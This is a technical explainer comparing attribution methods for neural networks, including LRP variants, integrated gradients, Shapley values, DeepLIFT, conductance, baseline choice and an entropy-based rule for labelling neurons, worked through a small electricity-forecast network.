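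This protection depends on including the bias in the pre-activation, which published versions of the rule don't all do. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023), which describes a software package for attribution, includes it in every variant. *EVO-LRP* (2025), a method for tuning LRP on images, leaves it out of its formulas. Without the bias, the denominator at g1 is 2 − 2 = 0 and the shares are undefined. Even near that point, the shares are extreme. At an hour of 0.9, h1's share of g1 is 2,000%, and at 1.1 it is −2,000%, although g1 itself has only fallen from 1.1 to 0.9.

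The usual remedy is the ε-rule, which adds a small constant ε to the denominator if the pre-activation is zero or positive and subtracts it if the pre-activation is negative. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* uses an ε of 0.1, while *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a test on images of simple objects, uses 0.001. With an ε of 0.1 at every layer and the biases included, the example inputs receive 1.77, −0.80 and 0. With the biases left out, the same ε gives about 13.2, −12.0 and 0. The ε-rule prevents the division by zero, but these values are useless for explaining a forecast of 4.

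The stabiliser also absorbs relevance, and a very large ε absorbs all of it. With an ε of 1 and the biases included, the relevance of temperature falls to 0.71 and that of the hour to −0.18. The loss is greatest at neurons with small pre-activations. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025), which proposes an alternative to these adjustments, describes the ε-rule as absorbing relevance where contributions are weak or contradictory. This can remove noise in a large image network, but in the example network the contradictory contributions occur at g1, which supplies half the forecast.

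### Keeping only positive contributions

Another family of rules treats positive and negative contributions separately so that they don't cancel. The simplest, often written z⁺, discards the negative contributions. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) defines it using only positive weights and positive inputs, with no bias.

In the example, the output again gives 2 each to g1 and g2. All of g1's relevance goes to h1, because h2's contribution to g1 is negative, and all of g2's relevance goes to h2. Temperature then receives the 2 from h1 and two thirds of the 2 from h2, and the hour receives the remaining third. The result is about (3.33, 0.67, 0).

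The hour's relevance has changed from −1 to +0.67. A later hour raises h2, which raises g2 and lowers g1, and g1 counts double in the output. The positive-only rule keeps the effect through g2 and drops the one through g1. Temperature's effects on g1 cancel in this region, where g1 equals 2 − x2, but the rule still sends all of g1's relevance to temperature. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that split a prediction into a sum, warns that some LRP rules can assign relevance to an input that has no effect.

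Conservation of relevance is a poor guide to which explanation to believe. This rule conserves relevance perfectly, assigning none to the biases, but gets the direction of the hour's effect wrong, while the basic rule gets the direction right despite leaving three quarters of the output with the biases.

The γ-rule multiplies positive weights by 1 + γ before calculating the shares. Setting γ to 0 gives the basic rule, and as γ becomes very large, the γ-rule approaches the positive-only rule. The table uses the form without biases, as given in *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025). It also includes Bach and colleagues' original version of the positive-only rule, which keeps positive biases in the denominator.

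| Rule | Temperature | Hour | Recent use | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with biases | 2 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| ε = 0.1, with biases | 1.77 | −0.80 | 0 | 3.03 |
| γ = 0.25, no biases | 6 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| γ = 1, no biases | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive-only, no biases | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Positive-only, with positive biases | 2.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Absolute shares, no biases | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

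Every row uses the same network and input. Someone could choose γ to make the hour look harmful, irrelevant or helpful, and the values would still add up to 4.

The rows are easier to reconcile once we see that each rule measures something different. The basic rule shows how much each input's term adds to the local linear formula. The ε-rule shows roughly the same thing but discounts weakly activated neurons. The positive-only rule shows which inputs supplied the positive signals that reached the output, whatever else those inputs did. This can help find the part of an image that a classifier responded to, but it doesn't show whether the forecast would rise or fall if the hour changed, which is how readers usually interpret a plus or minus sign.

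### Contribution propagation

Two years before LRP, Landecker, Thomure and colleagues (2013) published contribution propagation, a method with the same backward structure, in *Interpreting Individual Classifications of Hierarchical Networks*. To compute a node's contribution, the method multiplies the node's share of each node it feeds by that receiving node's contribution, then adds the products.

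This method passes back contributions rather than gradients because sensitivity alone does not show which feature produced a score. For example, the classifier 2·x1 + 2·x2 gives 4 for both (3, −1) and (−1, 3), with the same gradient each time, but the positive contribution comes from x1 in the first case and x2 in the second.

In contribution propagation, the shares at each node must be non-negative and add up to 1. Landecker and colleagues worked with image networks that alternate two kinds of node. One kind measures how closely its inputs match a stored pattern, and inputs nearer to the pattern get larger shares. The other passes on its largest input, which gets a share of 1, split among any inputs that tie for largest. Neither kind computes a weighted sum. Negative contributions originate only at the final linear classifier, where a feature's contribution is its value times its weight.

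Those limits on the shares would be a problem for the example network. Both g1 and g2 contribute +2 to the output, and non-negative shares of positive amounts can't be negative, so any extension of the method that kept the limits would have to give the hour zero or positive credit.

Landecker and colleagues set the final classifier's bias to zero to make the explanations easier to display. This did not reduce accuracy in their test of telling chairs from dalmatians, which averaged 94% without a bias and 93% with one. They say that the method also works with biases, but don't show how to divide them. The explanations still helped the researchers spot reliance on the background, which they judged to be the main reason that about 5 of 60 test images were classified correctly.

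### Carrying shares forward through a small network

*A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks* (Oh, 2025) presents NNexplainer, which is designed for small networks for tabular data. It keeps a list at each neuron of how much every input has contributed, and updates the lists from the first layer to the output. At each neuron, it multiplies the incoming lists by the weights, adds them up, and multiplies the result by a "transformation rate", which is the neuron's output divided by its weighted sum.

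Oh's worked example has inputs of 6, 6 and 10 and two hidden neurons. The first has a weighted sum of 0.6 − 1.2 + 4 = 3.4, which ReLU leaves unchanged, so its rate is 1. The second has a sum of −1.2, which ReLU turns into 0, so its rate is 0 and its list becomes all zeros. Multiplying the first neuron's three terms by its output weight of 0.4 gives contributions of 0.24, −0.48 and 1.6, which add up to the output of 1.36.

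In a network without biases, this is the basic LRP rule calculated in the other direction, because multiplying the weights and rates from input to output gives the same products as multiplying them from output to input. In both methods, a ReLU neuron with a negative sum passes on nothing, and the inputs that kept it off get no credit. Oh compares the method with LIME and SHAP but not with LRP.

The main gap in Oh's method is that none of its formulas includes biases, so the published algorithm computes each layer's outputs from the weights alone. For the example network at (2, 1, 1), this gives contributions of 2, 1 and 0, which effectively explain a different network that forecasts 3. The hour's contribution again has the wrong sign. Including the biases in the weighted sums gives 2, −1 and 0, as before, and leaves 3 unassigned.

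A third option uses the network's true activations but leaves the biases out of the sums. The rate at g1 is then 1 divided by 0. Oh sets the rate to 0 whenever the sum is 0, which removes g1's contribution. The inputs get 1.33, 0.67 and 0, which add up to half the forecast.

Oh demonstrates the method on Boston house prices. For one case, the network predicts a price of about $29,060, and the contributions of the 13 inputs add up exactly to that prediction. The number of rooms contributes $71,670, and the other inputs together offset most of that. NNexplainer gives the share of poor residents a contribution of -$8,560, while SHAP gives it +$2,140. These results need not conflict, because NNexplainer compares the case with zero and SHAP compares it with the average prediction, and this district has a smaller share of poor residents than most.

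The paper also trains a second neural network to imitate a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, and finds that the number of rooms now lowers the predicted price. Oh attributes the reversal to a difference between neural networks and random forests. That may be right, but both explanations came from neural networks, and retraining alone can change the weights enough to change the contributions.

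### Does depth matter?

Oh claims that the method works regardless of the number of hidden layers and neurons, and that vanishing gradients do not interrupt it. Oh's reason is that the lists update normally as long as the hidden layers' outputs are not zero. Zero outputs are routine with ReLU, and at least one neuron is inactive for 77% of the example network's inputs. Oh's worked example shows that these zeros do no harm by themselves.

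The same steps can run through any number of layers, but the results may not mean the same thing at every depth. One way to test this is with a simple chain of neurons, each computing ReLU(0.5·a + 0.5), where a is the previous neuron's activation. If the input is 1, every neuron has an activation of 1. After ten layers, lowering the input from 1 to 0 reduces the output by only about 0.001, because each layer halves the effect.

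If the weighted sums include the biases, every rate is 1 and the input's contribution is 0.001. This contribution shrinks with depth exactly as the gradient does, and the biases account for the other 0.999. If the sums leave out the biases but the activations still include them, every rate is 2, which cancels the halving. The calculation then attributes the whole output of 1 to the input, a thousand times its real effect. With one layer, it would overstate the effect only twofold.

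So depth matters whenever the network has biases, as most do. In a network without them, the contributions always add up to the output, so they cannot all fade away. They can still grow large and cancel, as they do for the Boston house. A small error in the weights or inputs can then greatly change any one contribution.

### Choosing rules for larger architectures

Most LRP software needs a rule for each type of layer, so a new network design needs new code. Lee and Millan Arias avoid this with DynamicLRP, which attaches rules to elementary operations such as multiplication, addition and taking a maximum. Their rules for 47 operations covered 31,440 of the 31,465 steps (99.92%) in the recorded calculations of 15 networks for images, language and sound.

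Addition was the hardest operation to handle. Software that calculates gradients records each operation but often discards the numbers that went into a sum, because computing the gradient doesn't require them. LRP uses those numbers to work out the shares. DynamicLRP therefore postpones the division, recovers the missing numbers from elsewhere in the record, and then completes the postponed steps.

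For sums, Lee and Millan Arias propose splitting relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values. If 5 and −3 add up to 2, they receive 1.25 and 0.75, so −3 gets positive relevance even though it lowered the sum. If the rule were applied to adding the bias at g1, the bias would receive all the relevance, because the other contributions add up to 0. The 99.92% figure therefore shows that a rule exists for nearly every step, but not that each rule gives a sensible answer.

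Researchers often use deletion tests to choose between rules. These tests hide the inputs in order of relevance and measure how the output changes. On the image network VGG16, DynamicLRP scored 1.77, compared with 1.69 for an established LRP package and 0 for random rankings. On a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, it scored 1.46, while gradient times input did no better than chance. The transformer result used a γ of 130 in the convolutional layer, which makes the rule there close to the positive-only rule.

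In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) used a deletion test to pick the rules for each of three models that identify cell types from gene activity. The best set differed between models. One set of rules for attention layers scored higher than another on the first model (1.28 to 1.20) but lower on the second (0.95 to 1.09). Gradient times input scored −0.60 and −0.12 on those two models, below random rankings.

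These results support the modified rules on large networks, but not the basic rule, which is the same as gradient times input wherever ReLU is the only nonlinearity. They also do not show that the modified rules would be better on a small ReLU network, since gradient times input may fail on large networks because of attention and other operations that a small ReLU network lacks.

Rules can also be mixed across layers, which widens the choice further. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports that this tends to match a model's behaviour better than any single rule, and *EVO-LRP* uses an evolutionary search to choose the settings automatically. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* says the main drawback of the modified rules is that these settings must be adjusted for each dataset. A rule chosen by its deletion score is also partly a substitute for deletion itself, which takes many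 runs of a large model for every prediction. With three inputs, testing every combination of deletions takes eight forward passes, including the original one.

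## Sharing credit relative to a reference input

The basic LRP rule divides the whole output, and in the example network it assigns 3 of the 4 units to the biases. Other methods divide the difference between this output and the output for a second input, called the reference input or baseline. For the reference (0, 0, 0), the example network gives 2, because the bias of g1 keeps that neuron at 1 while the other neurons are at 0. The forecast for (2, 1, 1) is 4, so these methods share the difference of 2 among the inputs.

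*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* justifies the reference by noting that, to assign blame, people compare what happened with what would have happened without the cause. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* that even a linear model needs this comparison. If an input has weight w and value x, its credit relative to a reference value x' is w·(x − x'). Crediting the input with w·x assumes a reference of zero.

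With a fixed reference, the unassigned part of the output is the output at the reference, which is 2 for every prediction. In the exact trace, it varied between regions. Biases receive no credit because they are the same for the input and the reference, but they still affect the credits by determining when neurons switch. The drawback is that an input feature equal to its reference value always gets zero credit.

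### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the reference x' to the input x and adds up the effect of each small step. For a network F, the credit of input i is:

(x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i(x' + α·(x − x')) dα

Here α is the fraction of the line covered so far, and the integral is the output's average sensitivity to input i along the line. The credits always add up to F(x) − F(x'), a property called completeness.

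In the example, the points on the line are (2α, α, α). The pre-activation of h2 is 3α − 1, so h2 becomes active at α = 1/3, and so does g2. The pre-activation of h3 stays at −1.

| Part of the line | Formula for y | Output | Sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 2·x1 + 2 | rises from 2 to 3.33 | 2, 0, 0 |
| Remaining two thirds | x1 − x2 + 3 | rises from 3.33 to 4 | 1, −1, 0 |

The average sensitivity to temperature is 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33. Temperature rises by 2, so its credit is 2.67. The average sensitivity to the hour is −0.67, and the hour rises by 1, so its credit is −0.67. Recent use gets 0, and the three credits add up to 2.

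Gradient times input gives temperature a credit of only 2, because it uses the slope at the end of the line and leaves out the steeper stretch before h2 becomes active. Its credits also jump at region boundaries. With temperature at 2 and the hour at 1, raising recent use from 2 to 2.1 raises the forecast by 0.1, but the gradient-times-input credit for recent use jumps from 0 to 2.1. The integrated-gradients credit rises from 0 to only 0.19.

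Software usually approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at points along the line. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* finds that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to come within 5% of the integral, and recommends checking that the credits add up. In a small ReLU network, one can find the switching points and calculate the credits exactly, as above.

Other routes from the reference to the input also give credits that add up to the difference. In the example, raising temperature first and then the hour gives temperature a credit of 3 and the hour −1. Raising the hour first gives temperature 2 and the hour 0, because the hour has no effect while temperature is 0. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that the straight line is the only single route that always treats interchangeable inputs equally.

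### Shapley values

Another way to avoid favouring one order is to average over all of them. This gives the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Let v(S) be the output when the inputs in the set S have their actual values and the rest have their reference values. With d inputs, the credit of input i is:

φ_i = Σ |S|!·(d − |S| − 1)!/d! · [v(S with i) − v(S)]

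The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) gives an equivalent description in which we change the inputs one at a time in a random order, and each input's credit is the average change in output it causes over all orders. The changes in any one order add up to the full difference, so their averages do too.

| Inputs at their actual values | Output |
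|---|---|
| Neither temperature nor hour | 2 |
| Temperature | 5 |
| Hour | 2 |
| Temperature and hour | 4 |

Changing recent use makes no difference in any row. Temperature adds 3 if it changes before the hour and 2 if it changes after it, so its credit is the average, 2.5. The hour adds 0 or −1, so its credit is −0.5.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on Shapley values and proves that no other way of splitting a prediction into a sum has all of a certain set of desirable properties. One of these is consistency: if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before to every set of other inputs, that input's credit must not fall.

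Integrated gradients also has a uniqueness proof, but the proofs for the two methods start from different requirements, so they can't settle which method to use. For example, suppose a function returns the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the reference is zero for both. Integrated gradients credits the whole output to the 1, because that input stays the smaller one along the straight line from the reference to the actual inputs. Shapley values give each input half the credit, because raising either one alone from zero leaves the minimum at zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* calls the preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

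Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the network's output for every combination of actual and reference values. That is easy with three inputs, but the 57 inputs of the spam dataset have more than 10¹⁷ combinations, so SHAP software approximates the Shapley values.

### DeepLIFT's rescale rule

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, needs no averaging over points or orders. It runs the network on the reference and on the input, then passes the difference in output backwards in a single pass. Its rescale rule gives each neuron a multiplier:

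m = (change in activation) / (change in pre-activation)

DeepLIFT passes the difference back through a weighted sum using the sum's weights. To find an input's overall multiplier, it multiplies the weights and multipliers along each route from the input to the output, then adds the products. The input's credit is its overall multiplier times its change from the reference. If a neuron's pre-activation has hardly changed, DeepLIFT uses the neuron's gradient as its multiplier to avoid dividing by a number close to zero.

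| Neuron | Pre-activation, reference to input | Activation, reference to input | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 |
| h2 | −1 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 0.67 |
| h3 | −1 to −1 | 0 to 0 | 0 (gradient) |
| g1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 (gradient) |
| g2 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | 1 |

The output changes by 2 per unit of h1, and by −2 + 1 = −1 per unit of h2. The overall multiplier for temperature is therefore 2·1 − 1·0.67 = 1.33, and its credit is 2.67. The hour's credit is −0.67 and the credit for recent use is 0, the same as with integrated gradients.

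The results match because the multiplier of h2, 0.67, is also its average slope along the line, and no other change of slope affects the calculation, since g1 stays active throughout and g2 becomes active when h2 does. In general, however, integrated gradients averages the product of the slopes along a route, while DeepLIFT multiplies their averages. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* points out that the chain rule does not hold for average slopes. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that the two methods are equivalent within each layer, which makes DeepLIFT a layer-by-layer version of integrated gradients.

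They disagree at (2, 3, 1), where the forecast is also 4. On the line from zero to this point, h2 becomes active a fifth of the way along and g1 becomes inactive two thirds of the way along.

| Input | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Shapley values | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 1) | 2.67, −0.67, 0 | 2.67, −0.67, 0 | 2.5, −0.5, 0 | 2, −1, 0 |
| (2, 3, 1) | 2.4, −0.4, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 2.5, −0.5, 0 | 2, 3, 0 |

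The pre-activation of g1 falls by 2, from 1 to −1, while its activation falls by only 1, from 1 to 0, so DeepLIFT halves every contribution that passes through g1. Integrated gradients instead weights the contributions of h1 and h2 through g1 by the fraction of each one's change that occurs while g1 is active, which is two thirds for h1 and seven twelfths for h2.

DeepLIFT can also give different credits for networks that compute the same function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* illustrates this with two networks:

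- ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))
- ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Both networks output 1 for the input (3, 1) and 0 for the reference (0, 0), and integrated gradients credits the inputs with 1.5 and −0.5 in each. DeepLIFT gives the same credits for the upper network but 2 and −1 for the lower one. This difference is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how the inputs affect the output. It matters less for a trace through particular neurons, which should depend on how the network is built.

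### Conductance

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, extend integrated gradients to hidden neurons. A neuron's conductance is the part of the inputs' credit that flows through it. For input i and a neuron with activation a, it is:

(x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂a · ∂a/∂x_i dα

The integral follows the same straight line as before. Adding up the results for all the inputs gives the neuron's total conductance, and the totals within each layer add up to the difference in output. At (2, 1, 1), with a reference of zero, recent use contributes nothing and the other inputs give:

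| Neuron | From temperature | From the hour | Total conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| h2 | −1.33 | −0.67 | −2 |
| h3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| g1 | 1.33 | −1.33 | 0 |
| g2 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 |

The total for g1 is zero because g1 accounts for none of the difference between the two forecasts. It supplies 2 of the 4 units of output, but its activation is also 1 at the reference, where it supplies the entire output of 2.

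Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) prove in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that a neuron's total conductance is the sum, along the line, of each small change in its activation times the output's sensitivity to that neuron. The activation of g1 rises from 1 to 1.67 in the first third of the line and then falls back to 1. With an output weight of 2, the rise adds 1.33 to the total and the fall subtracts the same amount. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) notes that a hidden neuron can reverse direction like this even though each input moves in only one direction.

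So a neuron can affect the forecast even when its total conductance is 0. Someone who kept only neurons with high conductance would discard g1, and the forecast would drop to 2. The breakdown by input is more informative, because it shows that temperature and the hour had opposite effects on g1 that cancelled out.

### Is conductance better than activation times gradient?

A simpler measure multiplies a neuron's activation by the output's sensitivity to it. In a ReLU network, this equals the neuron's relevance under the basic LRP rule, so it gives 4 for h1, −2 for h2, and 2 each for g1 and g2. Only g1's score differs from its conductance, because g1 is the only neuron active at the reference.

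Dhamdhere and colleagues use several very small networks to argue for conductance. In one, a neuron y = 2x feeds an output that rises with y until it levels off at 1. (The published formula uses the maximum of y and 1, but the argument only works with the minimum.) At x = 1 the output is flat, so its gradient is 0 and activation times gradient gives the neuron no credit, while conductance gives it a credit of 1.

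Dhamdhere and colleagues give another example to show that activation times gradient can overshoot, but the input they use doesn't show this. The network passes x unchanged to a neuron y and outputs ReLU(y − 1). Their input is just below 1, where the gradient is 0, so conductance and activation times gradient both give y a score of 0. The overshoot appears just above 1. At x = 1.1, the output and the conductance of y are both 0.1, but activation times gradient gives 1.1.

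They also compare conductance with internal influence, which Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) proposed in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. Internal influence is the output's average sensitivity to a neuron over a chosen set of inputs, such as all pictures of cats. Unlike conductance, it does not multiply that sensitivity by how much the neuron changes. In the example network, g1 has an internal influence of 2 and g2 has an internal influence of 1 for any set of inputs, because those are their output weights.

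Dhamdhere and colleagues object that internal influence can have the wrong sign. If a neuron computes −x and the network outputs that value unchanged, raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1, but the neuron's influence is +1. Leino and colleagues reply that influence measures sensitivity, so it need not add up to the change in output. They are right that +1 is the correct sensitivity, since raising the neuron's value would raise the output, but it is wrong as the neuron's share of the credit for the change in output.

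Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the scores on trained networks by switching off filters, which are sets of neurons that apply the same weights to different parts of an input. They used 100 images and 100 sentences from reviews to measure how well each score correlated with the resulting drop in the network's output.

| Measure | Image network | Sentiment network |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 0.79 | 0.88 |
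| Activation times gradient | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Internal influence | 0.49 | −0.43 |
| Activation alone | 0.07 | 0.19 |

Activation times gradient did best on both networks. Dhamdhere and colleagues call its advantage an artefact of the test, because switching off one filter at a time is much like measuring a gradient. The choice of comparison probably matters too, since switching a neuron off compares its activation with zero, while conductance compares it with its activation at the reference. In the example network, setting g1 to 0 lowers the forecast by 2, which equals g1's activation times gradient. Setting g1 to its reference value of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, which matches its conductance of 0.

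Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje tested scoring methods on a network that recognises handwritten digits. In each of two layers, they reset the 10% of neurons that had changed most from the reference to their reference values, and compared the effect on the output with the sum of those neurons' scores. Conductance had average errors of 458 and 256 in the two layers. Multiplying the gradient by the change in activation did about as well, with errors of 457 and 255, although they warn that this may not hold elsewhere. DeepLIFT with the rescale rule had errors of 454 and 255. DeepLIFT's default settings, which handle positive and negative changes separately in some layers, reduced the errors to 422 and 146 and took 15 seconds, compared with 564 seconds for conductance.

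The best evidence for conductance comes from a different task, in which Dhamdhere and colleagues chose the highest-scoring filters for sets of five image classes and trained a simple classifier on those filters alone. With 5 filters, the classifier reached 69% accuracy using conductance, 57% using activation times gradient and 49% using internal influence. With 20 filters, the figures were 88%, 84% and 73%. This suggests that conductance is good at finding filters that distinguish classes, but not necessarily at explaining a single prediction.

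Leino and colleagues' results favour internal influence, though they compared it with activation rather than conductance. They kept only the most influential neurons in a layer of 4,096 and tested whether the reduced network could still recognise a class. It recognised 95% of the pelicans, compared with 65% for the full network and 79% when they chose neurons by activation. For chainsaws, the figures were 71%, 14% and 21%. They chose how many neurons to keep to maximise these scores, which biases the comparison in favour of the reduced networks. In both studies, activation alone was a poor guide to a neuron's importance.

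### Choosing a reference for tabular data

The table shows the integrated-gradients credits for (2, 1, 1) with four references. For the last three, DeepLIFT and Shapley values give the same credits.

| Reference | Output there | Temperature | Hour | Recent use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (0, 0, 0) | 2 | 2.67 | −0.67 | 0 |
| Middle of each range (2, 2, 2) | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Another case (0, 3, 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
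| Another case (2, 1, 4) | 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Each input is the most important for at least one reference, and the hour's credit changes sign depending on the reference. For this prediction, the choice of reference matters much more than the choice among the three methods.

Zero is a convenient reference, but its position on a scale can be arbitrary, as it is for the hour, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that this can lead to odd results. The mean is easier to interpret, and the credits then show what was unusual about a case. But an input at its average value gets no credit, as with temperature in the second row.

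The mean can also be a combination that never occurs. Suppose the data contain only two reference cases, (2, 0, 1) and (2, 4, 1), both with a forecast of 5. Compared with either case, the hour contributes −1 to the forecast of 4. Compared with their mean, (2, 2, 1), which has a forecast of 3, the hour contributes +1. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) recommends calculating the credits against each real case and then averaging them, and notes that using the average case as the reference gives the same credits only for linear models.

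Averaging over real cases in this way gives marginal Shapley values. This still mixes input values from different cases, such as one day's temperature with another day's recent use, so the combinations may be unrealistic. Conditional Shapley values avoid this by averaging over values that plausibly accompany the known ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard, but the necessary distributions usually have to be estimated. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the two versions agree only when the inputs are independent.

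Marginal Shapley values are usually the better choice for tracing influence through a network. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* shows that conditional Shapley values can give an input the model ignores as much credit as a correlated input it uses. That credit may be useful for studying the data, but it doesn't reflect any influence passing through the network.

Mamalakis and colleagues tested how the reference affects the sharing of credit in a trained network with hidden layers of eight and five ReLU neurons. The network estimates the underlying global temperature, without year-to-year fluctuations, from a map of one year's simulated temperatures. For a map of 2022, it gave 15.4°C. With a map of zeros as the reference, most of the credit went to a broad band between 55° south and 55° north. With the 1850–1880 average as the reference, for which the network gave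 14.1°C, several land and ocean regions stood out, including the Himalayas, which had not been prominent with the zero reference. Integrated gradients and a SHAP approximation gave almost identical maps whenever they used the same reference, which the researchers attribute to the simple network and nearly linear task. They recommend using the same reference when comparing methods, because otherwise a difference between references can look like a disagreement between methods.

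*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* found a similar effect in a network with only three inputs, which predicts a chaotic system whose states form two lobes. With the mean state as the reference, integrated gradients gave the two lobes roughly symmetrical patterns of importance. With an extreme state on the left lobe as the reference, importance was close to zero near that state and increased towards the right lobe. SHAP with nearby real states as references gave a pattern much like plain sensitivity's. The paper compares these maps by eye and does not measure how much they differ, but the shift is easy to explain, since an input can look important simply because its value is far from the reference.

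Classifiers have a more natural neutral point. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, propose choosing a reference on the decision boundary, where the model favours neither class, though their experiments use only synthetic examples. A forecast has no such boundary, so the reference has to depend on what we want to explain. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje suggest asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" If we want to explain why today's electricity forecast is higher than yesterday's, the obvious reference is yesterday's input.

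## Giving first-layer neurons a role

The methods described so far trace one prediction at a time. A neuron role, such as "temperature neuron", describes what a hidden neuron does across many predictions. Roles are easiest to work out in the first hidden layer, because its neurons receive the input features directly.

Linear Lens, a method by Danish and colleagues for networks that forecast energy use, sorts first-layer neurons into three groups. Monosemantic neurons respond to one feature and polysemantic neurons respond to several. Neurons in the third group are called "dead", though they may still be active. The method has a separate set of labels for later layers.

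### The entropy rule

The rule takes four steps for each neuron i:

1. Multiply each input x_j by its weight w_ij into the neuron, drop the sign, and average over all the samples. The result is μ_ij.
2. Divide by the neuron's total to get each input's share: π_ij = μ_ij / Σ_j μ_ij
3. Calculate the entropy of the shares: e_i = −Σ_j π_ij·ln π_ij
4. Calculate the z-score, which is the neuron's entropy minus the layer's average entropy, divided by the standard deviation of the layer's entropies.

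A neuron with a z-score below −1.645 is monosemantic, one above 1.645 is dead, and the rest are polysemantic.

Entropy measures how evenly the shares are spread. It is 0 if one input has the whole share and reaches its maximum, ln d for d inputs, if all shares are equal. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) uses the same entropy of absolute shares to measure how complex an explanation is. Linear Lens uses entropy to classify neurons, which requires cutoffs.

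The table applies the rule to the example network, with (2, 1, 1) as the only sample.

| Neuron | Shares of temperature, hour, recent use | Entropy | z-score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | −1.41 | Polysemantic |
| h2 | 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.64 | 0.62 | Polysemantic |
| h3 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.80 | Polysemantic |

The label for h1 is wrong, because h1 responds only to temperature. More samples would not help, since h1's entropy is always 0. In a layer of three neurons, no z-score can be further from zero than √2 (about 1.41), so the rule labels all three neurons polysemantic whatever their weights are.

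### Why most neurons come out polysemantic

Danish and colleagues applied the rule to 40 layers, four for each of ten buildings. These were the first layers of plain networks, the gates that control what a recurrent network stores, and one part of the attention mechanism in transformers. Between 86% and 98% of the neurons in each layer were polysemantic. Of all 9,600 neurons, 8,916 (93%) were polysemantic, 508 (5%) monosemantic and 176 (2%) dead. Danish and colleagues conclude that the networks' internal representations are "highly entangled", and suggest that polysemantic processing may be essential in complex buildings.

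These percentages can't support that conclusion, because the cutoffs largely determine them. If a layer's entropies follow a normal distribution, 90% of the neurons fall between the cutoffs and 5% on each side, whatever the network has learned. With any other distribution, the squared z-scores in a layer still average 1, so by Chebyshev's inequality at most 1/1.645², or 37%, of the neurons can lie beyond the cutoffs. At least 63% must therefore be classed as polysemantic.

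The share of neurons labelled monosemantic, 5%, is what a normal distribution would give. Dead neurons are probably rarer because entropy cannot exceed ln 5 = 1.61 for five features. Every polysemantic example in the paper is within 0.2 of that maximum, which leaves little room for a neuron's entropy to be unusually high.

Danish and colleagues say that the cutoffs are relative to each layer. A relative rule can find the most concentrated neurons in a layer, but it can't show how many neurons depend on a single feature, or whether one building's network has more such neurons than another's.

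Raising e to the power of a neuron's entropy gives an absolute measure, the number of equally important features that would have the same entropy. This number is 1 for h1, 1.9 for h2 and 2 for h3. The table lists it for six of the neurons in the paper.

| Neuron | Shares of temperature, hour, recent use, day of year, day of week | Published label | Equivalent number of features |
|---|---|---|---|
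| House 1, plain network, 17 | 0.92, 0.03, 0.02, 0.02, 0.01 | Monosemantic | 1.5 |
| Residence 1, plain network, 5 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.05, 0.15, 0.10 | Monosemantic | 3.3 |
| Office, transformer, 0 | 0.05, 0.35, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | Monosemantic | 4.4 |
| House 3, recurrent network, 2 | 0.17, 0.15, 0.08, 0.44, 0.16 | Polysemantic | 4.2 |
| Residence 2, plain network, 12 | 0.28, 0.18, 0.18, 0.20, 0.16 | Polysemantic | 4.9 |
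| Residence 2, plain network, 8 | 0.22, 0.20, 0.18, 0.20, 0.20 | Dead | 5.0 |

The monosemantic neuron in the office network spreads its influence more evenly than the polysemantic one in House 3. The paper describes neuron 5 of Residence 1 as responding only to temperature, though the other features have a 40% share. Neurons 12 and 8 of Residence 2 have almost equally spread-out influence, but the paper describes one as combining four features and the other as having no clear role.

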